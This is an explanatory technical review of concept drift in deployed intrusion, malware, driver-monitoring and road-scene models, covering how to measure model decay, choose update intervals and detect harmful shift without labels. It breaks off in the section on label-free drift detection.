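# Keeping Safety-Relevant Models Reliable as Attacks, Roads and Devices Change: Updating Deployed Models and Assessing the Updates

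## What changes after a model is deployed, and why updating it is also a risk

Many safety and security products contain a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers train the model on a fixed dataset, test it and put it into service, where it may run for years. Meanwhile, attackers write new malicious software, offices install new applications, carmakers change cabin cameras, and the seasons change. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Security researchers mostly call it concept drift, especially when the change builds up over time.

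Operators respond to shift by updating the model. The same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce both the model's mistakes and its correct decisions, so an update that repairs one weakness can create another. The operator may not notice until an earlier attack or weather condition returns.

### Four kinds of model

A network intrusion detector monitors traffic between computers and raises an alarm when some of it resembles an attack. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) describes how many detectors work from flow records because encryption now hides much of the content. A flow record summarises one communication, listing the computers involved, the ports and protocol they used, and statistics such as size and duration. The detector scores each flow or labels it benign or malicious. It misses attacks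 with ordinary statistics and flags harmless traffic with unusual ones.

A malware detector classifies a program as malicious or harmless based on its file or a log of what it does when it runs. The detector tends to miss new malware variants that lack the patterns in its training data, and it sometimes blocks a legitimate installer.

Driver-monitoring systems estimate whether a driver is distracted or tired. *Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System* (2025) lists their inputs as images, video, or physiological data such as gaze and heart rate. They commonly mistake a proper look over the shoulder for distraction, and *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection* (2025) calls the resulting false alarms a major obstacle to trust. These models also generalize poorly to new data. *A Review Paper of the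 Effects of Distinct Modalities and ML Techniques* (2025) describes a detector that had trouble on other datasets even when the distraction classes, camera angle and type of data matched.

A road-scene model takes camera images, sometimes with laser range data, and labels each pixel (road, pavement, pedestrian) or draws a box around each object. Its errors include missing a pedestrian at dusk and labelling a shadow as an obstacle.

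### Three ways the data can shift

Write x for the input and y for the correct answer. The data a model meets follow a joint distribution P(x, y), and there are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y given x) = P(y) · P(x given y)

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, sort shifts by which of these pieces changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the probability of each label for a given input, P(y given x), stays the same. For example, when a company opens a new web service, a once rare kind of flow record becomes common, but each such record is just as likely to be benign as before. Similarly, when a carmaker moves the cabin camera from the steering column to the mirror, the images look different, but a person would still give them the same labels.

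In prior probability shift, P(y) changes but the inputs within each class look the same as before. For example, a criminal group might start a campaign that makes malicious flows ten times as common, with each flow looking like last month's. Similarly, a haulage firm might take on night work, so that drowsy drivers make up a larger share of the video.

Concept shift is a change in P(y given x), the probability of a label given the input. For example, if thieves begin to send stolen files through a popular file-sharing service, flow records that almost always came from ordinary work will now sometimes come from theft. Similarly, a glance at the central screen is probably distraction in one car, but is often a routine check in a car that shows the speed only on that screen. After such a change, some of the old labels are wrong, and a model that reproduces its training data perfectly will repeat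 those errors.

Terminology is inconsistent. González and colleagues list seven other names for prior probability shift alone. Many papers use "virtual drift" for a change in P(x) and "real drift" for a change in P(y given x). Virtual drift seems harmless only while the new inputs fall in regions that the training data covered, though some papers treat it as harmless in general. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) does so, but adds that virtual drift still needs detecting because it can trigger false alarms and needless, resource-intensive adaptation. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) uses "expansionary" virtual drift for the case where inputs come from regions the model's training data did not cover. For example, snow does not change what counts as road, but a model trained only on clear roads has never had to find road under snow.

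Real changes usually affect several of these quantities at once, but distinguishing them is still useful because it affects what the operator can do with the old data. The old labels remain correct and worth keeping if only P(x) has changed, but if P(y given x) has changed, training on them can teach the model outdated answers.

### Who or what causes the change, and how fast it comes

Some changes happen for reasons unrelated to the model. Firmware updates alter how devices communicate, a supplier substitutes a camera sensor, fog settles, or a new driver wears sunglasses. For intrusion detectors, *A Concept Drift Stream Generator for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Costa, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) lists new web services, altered infrastructure and changes in staff behaviour among the harmless causes of change.

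Adversaries differ because they react to the detector. Malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools and revise the code until nothing flags it, according to earlier research that *Trident* (2026) cites. Malware therefore shifts towards whatever the current detector misses, and a successful update gives developers a reason to start again. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) warns that an adversary may also attack the update process itself, since new training data come partly from traffic and files that the adversary controls.

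Artificial intelligence may speed this up, though the evidence so far is mixed. *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (Geller, 2025) reports that Google found at least five malware families that use AI to rewrite themselves and hide from defenders. But *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed 405 AI-linked malware samples and found that only 12 had reached computers in actual use.

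Shifts also differ in their timing. Sudden drift happens at an identifiable time, such as when firmware is released or equipment fails. In gradual drift, old and new coexist while the new becomes dominant, as when a firm replaces its laptops a few at a time. Many authors treat incremental drift as a separate type, in which conditions pass through intermediate states with no clear boundary, as when a lens clouds over. Costa and colleagues, however, use "incremental" for the mixture of old and new, so readers have to check each paper's definitions. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns, as with the seasons. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) calls sudden drift the easiest to detect.

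Costa and colleagues show how sudden and recurring drift affect a model that is never updated. They used clustering to divide CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of labelled network traffic, into two "concepts", each containing both benign and malicious flows but as unlike the other as possible. They trained a random forest, a standard classifier built from many decision trees, on the first batch of 10,000 flows and scored it on the later ones. Its F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms where 1.0 is perfect, stayed above 0.9 and close to 1.0 until the second concept arrived, then fell to slightly above 0.5. In a second stream with a stronger shift, F1 fell to about 0.4, but it returned to its earlier level when the first concept came back after 50,000 flows, even though the model had not changed. The researchers made these shifts severe on purpose, so the drop doesn't estimate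 how quickly detectors age in practice. The recovery matters more here, because if an operator had replaced the model during the shift with one fitted only to the new traffic, the replacement would not have been trained on the old traffic when it returned.

### What a small shift costs when attacks are rare

An operator needs a measure of harm, and overall accuracy is a poor one. Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and a detector catches 95% of the malicious flows and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the benign ones. It would classify 99.9% of flows correctly, but it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and only 95 true ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

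Three measures show this. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 95 out of 10,095, or 0.94%. Recall is the share of real cases caught, here 95%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays low unless both are high, and here it is 0.019.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, set out the problem with Bayes' theorem. If I is an intrusion and A an alarm, then

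P(I given A) = P(I) · P(A given I) / [P(I) · P(A given I) + P(not I) · P(A given not I)]

Axelsson imagined a small installation with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. A detector that caught every one of those records would still need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Similarly, the false-alarm rate in the 10-million-flow network would have to fall from 0.1% to roughly 1 in 105,000 for half the alarms to be real.

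The table compares a shift in traffic that doubles the false-alarm rate to 0.2%, which is still small, with a day on which attacks become ten times as common and the detector's two error rates stay fixed. The last row uses 21.4 seconds per alarm, a figure from *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023).

| | Starting point | False-alarm rate doubles | Attacks ten times as common |
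|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows a day | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| True alarms | 95 | 95 | 950 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 20,000 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | 0.94% | 0.47% | 8.7% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| F1 score | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.16 |
| Time to check every alarm | 60 hours | 119 hours | 65 hours |

With eight-hour shifts, the doubling raises the number of analysts needed from between seven and eight to about fifteen. If the staff stays the same size and reads alarms in no useful order, it gets to about half of them, including about 48 of the 95 true ones. The detector's recall is still 95%, but people now act on fewer than half of the malicious flows. An attack usually spans several flows, so the loss counted in whole attacks would be smaller. In the last column, precision rises ninefold although the detector is no better than before, so a change in precision alone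 is weak evidence of whether a model has aged.

The 21.4 seconds come from a laboratory task in which 51 participants, recruited largely through university computing courses, judged simulated alarms about suspicious logins. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Median precision in the participants' own decisions was 0.80 in the first group and 0.33 in the second, and the second group took about 40% longer. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised. In that paper, "false alarm rate" means the share of alarms that are false, whereas in the calculation above it means the share of benign flows that set off an alarm. By the paper's definition, the example network's rate is 99%, compared with at most 86% in the experiment.

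Real security centres look more like the example than the laboratory. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) analyses 115 million network alerts from one American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's rule-based monitoring tool raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day for a security team of nine, and about 0.01% of alerts belonged to successful attacks. The tool's network alerts also could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks. The data come from one site with an unusually open network, but few others have published such figures. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts under this load write blanket suppression rules and skim by severity score, which leaves blind spots that capable attackers can use.

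### The options, and why fine-tuning forgets

An operator whose model has drifted can leave it alone. This is sometimes correct, as when the change is harmless or about to reverse.

The operator can retrain from scratch on old and new data together. This avoids forgetting, but it takes a lot of computation each time, and the old data must still be available. Training on everything at once may have another advantage, since *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) found a benefit over sequential training even when all the data came from the same distribution. However, old data also becomes outdated, and after a concept shift some of its labels are wrong.

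Fine-tuning needs relatively little computation because the operator continues training the current weights on new data only. Continual learning modifies fine-tuning so that the model can go through a series of updates without forgetting what it learned earlier, for instance by mixing stored old examples into each update. Test-time adaptation changes the model during use, from unlabelled inputs alone.

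All the options that build on existing weights face the stability-plasticity dilemma. A model that is too stable cannot learn the new attack or adapt to the new camera, while one that is too plastic does so but forgets what it learned before. This forgetting can be severe. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) traces the term "catastrophic" to McCloskey and Cohen, who noted in 1989 that small neural networks forgot far more drastically than people do.

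Fine-tuning causes forgetting because it trains only on new data. Each training step moves the weights a short distance against the gradient g_new, the direction in which the error on the new data rises fastest. If the step size is η and g_old is the gradient for the old data, the error on the old data changes by roughly −η · (g_old · g_new). That error falls when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions and rises when they conflict, with no old examples in training to correct it. Because all inputs share the same weights, training a detector to accept a new backup service also changes how it classifies data theft that resembles a backup. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a bound on the damage per step that grows with the step size and with the square root of the current training error. The risk is therefore greatest at the start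 of an update for a large shift, when the error on the new data is highest.

Some of what looks like forgetting is reversible. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small language model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped with only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered even though none of those facts reappeared in training, and then slowly eroded. The collapse occurred because all the old internal representations shifted together, which hid the facts without erasing them. Removing that shift eliminated the collapse, but the later erosion was real loss. We don't yet know whether intrusion detectors or road-scene models behave this way. For a deployed detector, the distinction matters mainly for repair, since an attack gets through whether the knowledge is hidden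 or gone.

Both leaving a model alone and updating it carry a risk, so a careful operator checks for each in a repeating cycle. The operator first measures how fast the unchanged model gets worse, then tries to notice harmful change early. This is hard because the true answers often arrive late. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points to this delay in labeling malware. The operator then obtains labels for new examples, updates the model, and looks for negative flips, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The operator decides whether to replace the old model only after this check. If the new model should replace it, the operator releases the new model in stages, keeps a way to reverse the release, and starts measuring again.

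## Measuring how fast an unchanged model gets worse

To measure ageing, engineers train a model on data up to some date, freeze it, and score it separately on each later week or month. The scores, in date order, form a decay curve. But many published results for malware detectors came from tests that mixed past and future data, which made the detectors look far better than they would have been in service.

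### Why a random split flatters a model

The usual test is ten-fold cross-validation. Engineers shuffle the dataset, divide it into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. This works well when all the examples come from one unchanging distribution. But malware comes in families of near-copies, and shuffling puts some members of almost every family into the training data, while a detector in service also has to classify malware from families that did not exist when its training ended.

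*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference for two published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. DREBIN applies a linear classifier to a list of an app's properties, such as the permissions it requests, and MaMaDroid uses information about which functions in the app call which others. In ten-fold cross-validation, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the same detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, DREBIN scored 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32.

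This problem can be worse in network data. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) trained a classifier to recognise types of application from encrypted 5G traffic. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, was 0.992 on a random split but fell to 0.567 when all the traffic from one recording had to stay on the same side of the split. Each recording contained a single app, so recognising the recording was enough to identify the type of application. A decision tree given only the recording's identifier scored 0.983 on the random split and exactly zero when whole recordings were kept apart. The 0.567 probably understates the classifier's performance, because some apps had only one or two recordings and were missing from the training data altogether. The identifier-only test takes seconds and is worth running before trusting a score. Driver-monitoring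 datasets have the same weakness when images of one driver appear on both sides of the split.

### Three constraints and one number

Pendlebury and colleagues set three constraints for a fair test:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and harmless examples must come from the same time window. If the malware dates from 2013 and the harmless apps from 2016, a detector can separate them by whether they use a function that Android introduced in between.
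3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to the share in actual use. For Android they chose 10%, from estimates between 6% and 18.8%. Too much malware in a test inflates precision, and therefore F1.

The third constraint applies only to test data. Engineers can choose whatever ratio works best for training.

To compare whole decay curves, the researchers defined Area Under Time, or AUT. If f(k) is the score in test period k and there are N periods, then

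AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

Suppose a detector's monthly F1 scores are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and the AUT is the mean of these three averages, 0.75. A detector that scores 1 every month has an AUT of 1.

AUT does not capture the shape of the curve. A detector that stays at 0.75 for four months also has an AUT of 0.75, and so does one that climbs from 0.60 to 0.90. An operator choosing an update date therefore also needs monthly scores, each computed only on that month's data. A cumulative score for the falling detector would still be around 0.75 in the fourth month, when its F1 for that month is 0.60.

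Each period also needs enough data. Pendlebury and colleagues used at least 1,000 apps per period as a rule of thumb. If 10% are malware, about 100 apps are malicious, and a recall near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a 5-point change from one month to the next may be chance.

A time-ordered test can also change which detector looks best. MaMaDroid had the highest published F1, up to 0.99, from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. Under the three constraints, its AUT over 24 months was 0.32, against 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.64 for a neural network with DREBIN's inputs. The neural network no longer led DREBIN in *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work with 259,230 apps and four test years. Over 48 months, DREBIN's AUT was 0.50 and the neural network's was 0.49, although both had scored about 0.85 in cross-validation.

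### Twelve years of Android malware

The longest public test, by Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), uses *LAMDA*, a dataset of just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. They trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, held back the apps from December of each year for a starting test, and never updated the models. They ran a similar test on API Graph, an older Android dataset, with training data from 2012. The table gives their results, in percent, for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees.

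| Test data | F1 | Missed malware | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA, 2013–14 | 97.5 | 1.7 | 2.69 |
| LAMDA, 2016–17 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 1.85 |
| LAMDA, 2018–25 | 47.2 | 64.1 | 1.30 |
| API Graph, 2013 | 86.0 | 22.4 | 0.33 |
| API Graph, 2014 | 66.8 | 47.7 | 0.48 |
| API Graph, 2015–18 | 68.2 | 45.0 | 0.61 |

On LAMDA, the detector ended up missing almost two thirds of the malware, while its false-alarm rate halved. Given 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, the detector would raise about 122 alarms when new, 98 of them correct. At the later error rates, it would raise about 48, 36 of them correct. The share of correct alarms would fall only from 80% to 75%, but the number of alarms would fall by more than half, so a team that judged the detector by its alarms might think that attacks had become rarer.

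The F1 figures need more caution than the missed-malware figures, because Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, which breaks the third constraint. If 10% of the apps were malware, the average error rates would give an F1 of about 0.88 at the start and about 0.49 at the end, which is a smaller but still severe decline. The starting test is also slightly easy, because the apps from December 2013 are older than much of the training data.

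F1 varied widely around these averages from year to year, with a standard deviation of about 28 points for 2016–17 and 27 points for 2018–25. It dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered in 2019–2022, and dropped again from 2023 to 2024. Some of these swings may come from the class ratio, because the researchers could not find enough malware to balance the classes in 2017 or from 2023 onwards, and a smaller share of malware lowers F1 even when the error rates stay the same. The share of malware missed does not depend on the class ratio, so it is better evidence that the detector got worse over time.

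The decline is milder on API Graph, where F1 falls about 19 points and then levels off. This is partly because API Graph's first score is for the year after training, when the model had already begun to get worse, whereas LAMDA's is for the training years themselves. API Graph also stops in 2018. Still, the levelling off in that data shows that a steep decline in the first year doesn't imply an equally steep one in the second.

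### Weeks and months on a backbone network

The best long recordings of network traffic come from CESNET, which runs the Czech national research network. The studies below classify connections by web service, so they show how ordinary traffic changes but provide little direct evidence about attacks. The traffic uses two encrypted protocols, TLS, which secures most web connections, and QUIC, a newer protocol that hides more of each connection from observers.

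In *When Handshakes Go Dark*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on one week of traffic from ten services, using only packet lengths and directions. On QUIC, macro-F1 fell by 4 points in one week and by 10 in three. On TLS, it did not fall in the first three weeks but was 20 points lower after 47 weeks. In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, Abbasi (2026) tracked a compact classifier for 102 services through the same year of TLS traffic and found a similar long-term decline.

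| Macro-F1, in percent | Training week | About 3 weeks later | 16–20 weeks | 33–35 weeks | 47 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues, QUIC | 85.3 | 75.1 | – | – | – |
| Guan and colleagues, TLS | 95.4 | 96.3 | 87.4 | 79.9 | 75.2 |
| Abbasi, TLS | – | 90.2 | 74.7 | 68.7 | – |

The two TLS rows differ in whether they span a change in the measuring software. In week 10 of the recording, the operator updated the flow exporter, the software that turns packets into flow records, which changed the recorded packet sequences. Abbasi therefore discarded the first ten weeks. Guan and colleagues trained on week 2, so all of their long-term scores are for a model trained on records from before the update and tested on records from after it. An unknown part of their 20-point loss comes from the update. Abbasi's model lost about as much without crossing the update, so the update can't fully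 explain ageing on this network.

Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, show how much damage such a change can do. Their benchmark runs two copies of a classifier through a dataset day by day. One copy stays frozen. For the other, the program measures how far each input feature's distribution has moved (s), weights it by the feature's importance to the model (w), and adds up the products:

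S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

When S passes a threshold, the program replaces the oldest training examples with new ones and retrains. On the year of TLS traffic, the frozen copy's F1 collapsed in March, which the researchers attribute to changes in the monitoring infrastructure, and averaged 0.546 over the year. The updated copy retrained 33 times and averaged 0.857. The gap between the copies directly estimates how much F1 is lost by leaving the model unchanged, though a single event accounts for much of it here. An operator would have had to update the model after that event anyway, but the gap doesn't show how fast the model normally gets worse.

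The ageing was also uneven across services. Soukup and colleagues detected drift at least once in 83 of 159 services, and a minority of services caused most of it. An average over all classes can look good while the model fails on the few that are changing.

Sharma and colleagues did not see the fast decline on QUIC, though they used the same four-week dataset. When they trained on the earlier traffic and tested on the last part of the month, macro-F1 was 0.781, the same as on a random split. The results probably differ because of the gap between training and test. Sharma and colleagues' test traffic came directly after the training traffic, while Guan and colleagues trained on one week and tested up to three weeks later. Sharma and colleagues also sorted traffic into 18 broad categories instead of ten specific services. Their macro-F1 fell to 0.588 when they tested only on servers absent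 from the training data. If that carries over, a traffic classifier may age mainly when services move to new servers, which can happen quickly or slowly.

### What flawed intrusion datasets do to the curve

Measurements of attack detection rely on weaker data. El Mahdaouy and colleagues list labelling errors, poor documentation and an artificial separation in time between benign and malicious traffic in two of the most widely used intrusion datasets, CIC-IDS-2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS-2018. They also report that detectors' scores drop substantially in time-ordered tests and on other datasets. Some of that drop comes from the detectors ageing, but the flaws in the datasets also distort the decay curves.

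The separation in time breaks the second constraint. A detector can then score well by recognising the period from some incidental property of the traffic, and its score will fall in the next period whether or not the attacks have changed.

An attack tool can send almost identical traffic thousands of times, so copies of training examples end up in the test data and raise the score. The score stays high while the experimenters use that tool and drops when they switch to another, so the curve mostly reflects their schedule of tools. Abbasi found that 1.8% of test flows had exactly the same packet sequence as a training flow, and reached the same conclusions after removing them.

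Labelling errors limit how high any score can go. Suppose a month of test data contains 1,000 malicious flows, and someone has also labelled 250 harmless flows as malicious. A perfect detector would appear to have a recall of 80%, because it would flag only 1,000 of the 1,250 flows labelled malicious. If next month's labels are correct, its measured recall will rise to 100%. If labelling errors become more common over time, the resulting drop in measured recall will look the same as ageing.

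Simulated traffic changes only when somebody changes the simulator, so a model tested on it can show a flat performance curve that would never occur on a live network. Simulation can also leave traces that reveal where the traffic came from. Sharma and colleagues rejected one dataset, USTC-TFC2016, because its harmless traffic came from a simulation appliance and its malware traffic from real networks, which would let a model separate the two by origin. They had found a similar problem in an earlier version of their own data, where the protocol field was 0 in 11,985 rows because one processing script could not read it. Of those rows, 99.9% belonged to one class.

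Malware collections have milder problems of this kind. TESSERACT and LAMDA took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines. They counted an app as malicious if at least four engines flagged it and harmless if none did, and dropped the rest. Dropping those apps removes many of the hardest cases, which probably makes the model look better at every point on the curve. Verdicts also take about a year to settle, according to earlier work cited by Pendlebury and colleagues, so the newest part of any malware decay curve is provisional.

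### From a decay curve to an update interval

The simplest way to set an interval is to choose the lowest acceptable score and see when the frozen model falls below it. Kan and colleagues report AUT for each three-month window after training, which suits this method well.

| AUT of F1, by months after training | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–9 | 10–12 | 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
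| Neural network, same inputs | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

With a minimum of 0.70, DREBIN lasts nine months. If collecting labels, training and testing take two months, work on the replacement has to begin by the end of month seven. DREBIN's AUT for the whole first year is 0.72, which is above the minimum, so an operator who looked only at that figure would have waited too long. The minimum also affects which model lasts longer. At 0.70 the neural network needs replacing after six months, but at 0.65 it lasts twelve months, while DREBIN still lasts only nine. A separate minimum for recall makes sense, given how LAMDA's detector failed.

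An operator who can put a price on missed attacks can also calculate how often to update. Suppose that t months after an update, the model misses r × t more attacks per month than it did when new, and that an update costs as much as K missed attacks. With an update every T months, the average monthly cost is K/T + rT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2K/r). If K is 20 and r is 10, the best interval is two months. This assumes that the model gets worse at a steady rate and that each update fully restores it. The first assumption is often a bad one, as the March collapse on the CESNET data shows.

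Soukup and colleagues argue against fixed schedules partly for this reason. Most scheduled retraining would happen when nothing important had changed. It also uses a lot of computation and can fit the model to features that will soon change again. A measured interval is still useful as an upper limit on how long to wait before retraining if no warning comes.

Labelling capacity limits how much new data a model can be retrained on. Kan and colleagues retrained DREBIN every month on all the new apps, which raised its 48-month AUT from 0.50 to 0.79. That took 201,490 labels, or about 138 a day. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand.

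These intervals do not apply to other products. With the same three constraints in mind, Kan and colleagues found an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months for a Windows malware detector and 0.97 over ten weeks for a detector that checks PDF files. They suggest that Windows changes more slowly than Android and that the PDF format is stable, though ten weeks may be too short to see ageing. On the CESNET network, one classifier design lost 10 points in three weeks on QUIC and nothing on TLS. The rate depends on the attackers, the platform, the input features, the classes and the recording equipment, so operators have to measure it on their own data. They should also repeat the measurement from several training dates, since a single curve may reflect one unusual year, and plan around the curve that falls fastest.

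## Detecting harmful change before the true answers are known

An update interval based on past decay cannot anticipate a sudden change, such as the March collapse on the Czech research network. Drift detectors are programs that monitor a deployed model's errors, inputs or confidence and raise an alarm when these change. Detectors that count errors measure harm directly, but they need the true answers, which in security often arrive months late. Detectors that monitor inputs or confidence work immediately because they don't need those answers, but the changes they detect are only indirect evidence of harm.

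### Counting errors

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, tracks a model's error rate. After i predictions with error rate p, the standard deviation of that rate is s = √(p(1 − p)/i). DDM stores the values of p and s from the point at which p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min, and declares drift at p_min + 3·s_min. Suppose p + s was lowest after 1,000 predictions, 50 of them wrong. Then p_min is 0.05, s_min is about 0.007, and the drift threshold is about 0.071. If the error rate on new predictions then doubles to 10%, DDM declares drift after about 400 of them.

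DDM averages over everything since its last reset, so it reacts slowly after a long stable period. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), from 2007, keeps a window of recent results and tries every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. It reports a change and drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

ε = √(ln(4/δ′) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, and δ′ is the permitted false-alarm probability divided by the window's length. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change.

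In *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection*, Drago, Lorusso and colleagues (2026) ran ADWIN and a similar drift detector, KSWIN, on the errors of two frozen intrusion detectors. KSWIN detected a sudden shift sooner but was more prone to false alarms. Both drift detectors needed the true label of every record. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) calls this need for labels a major restriction on such methods.

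A single error rate can also hide missed attacks. If the detector in the earlier 10-million-flow example missed every attack, its daily errors would rise only from about 10,005 to about 10,100, an increase within normal daily variation. An operator therefore has to track errors on malicious and benign flows separately.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

An operator without labels can still check whether the inputs have changed. A two-sample test measures the difference between a reference window of inputs and a new window, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

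The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time. If F_ref(x) is the share of reference values at or below x, and F_new(x) is the same share for the new window, the statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

Suppose five reference flows lasted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 seconds, and five new ones lasted 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 seconds. Four of the five reference flows lasted 4 seconds or less, but only one of the new flows did. This gap of 0.8 − 0.2 is the largest at any duration, so D = 0.6. With so few flows, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 36% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a change.

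For large windows of n and m values, the gap needed for an alarm at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(n·m)). The required gap is 0.061 for two windows of 1,000 flows and 0.006 for two windows of 100,000. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) likewise reports that larger windows make differences easier to detect. On a busy network, a test can therefore raise an alarm over a difference too small to matter.

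Testing more features produces more false alarms. Drago and colleagues used NSL-KDD, an old intrusion dataset with 41 features per connection. If nothing has changed and the features are independent, testing each one at the 5% level gives at least one false alarm in 88% of windows (1 − 0.95⁴¹). Hourly testing would produce about 49 false alarms a day. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but dividing by 41 still leaves about one window with a false alarm each day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a whole year below 5%, the operator would have to divide by about 359,000, the number of tests in a year. In 1,000-flow windows, this would raise the gap needed for an alarm from 0.061 to about 0.128, so the test would miss many real changes.

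Other tests compare all the features together, so they can also find changes in how features relate to one another. If X and X′ are random reference examples, Y and Y′ are random new ones, and E means an average, then

Energy distance = 2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

This is zero when the two distributions match, because new examples are then no farther from the old ones than the examples in each group are from each other. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses similarity instead of distance:

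MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2·E k(X, Y)

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* measures the similarity between two examples with k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), where σ is the median distance between examples. To judge whether the difference between two windows is unusually large, the program repeatedly shuffles examples between them and counts how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large. Testing all features together avoids the false alarms that build up when each feature is tested separately, but false alarms still accumulate when every window is tested. The study compares each batch only with the one before, so a slow change could go undetected if every step is small.

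### Changed data and lost performance

These tests show that inputs have changed, but not whether the model has got worse. The new web service described earlier changes the traffic but may not harm the detector, while theft through a file-sharing service can cause missed attacks even though the inputs barely change.

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) reports both false alarms and missed damage from a drift detector that monitored the internal activations of a model that processes radio signals. On one type of radio channel absent from training, the model's error stayed close to its reference level (0.99 to 1.09 times), but the detector raised an alarm in 59% of windows. On a familiar channel at 60 km/h, the error reached 2.7 times the reference level, and the detector missed it. A monitor based on estimated error did much better, raising an alarm in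 82% of windows where error was at least 1.5 times the reference level and in 9% of windows where it was at most 1.2 times.

Malware drift is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* trained decision trees on successive periods of Windows malware and checked whether changes in their rules predicted changes in accuracy in the next period. The best signal's rank correlation with the accuracy changes averaged 0.42 (1 would be perfect) when the trees told one malware family from another. When they told a family from harmless files, one signal had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another, so an operator could not interpret it the same way for both. Signals from two-week periods were weaker than those from two-month periods.

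*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that engineers rely on feature drift because labels are late or incomplete, even though drift correlates weakly with performance. It proposes estimating how much performance each possible repair would recover, so engineers can rank the problems a detector finds.

Another improvement is to measure only changes that affect the model's decisions. Drago and colleagues shuffle one feature's values among the flows in a batch and count how many predictions change, which gives the feature's importance, I, without labels. They then average the relative change over the most important features:

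δ = average of |I_new − I_ref| / max(I_new, I_ref)

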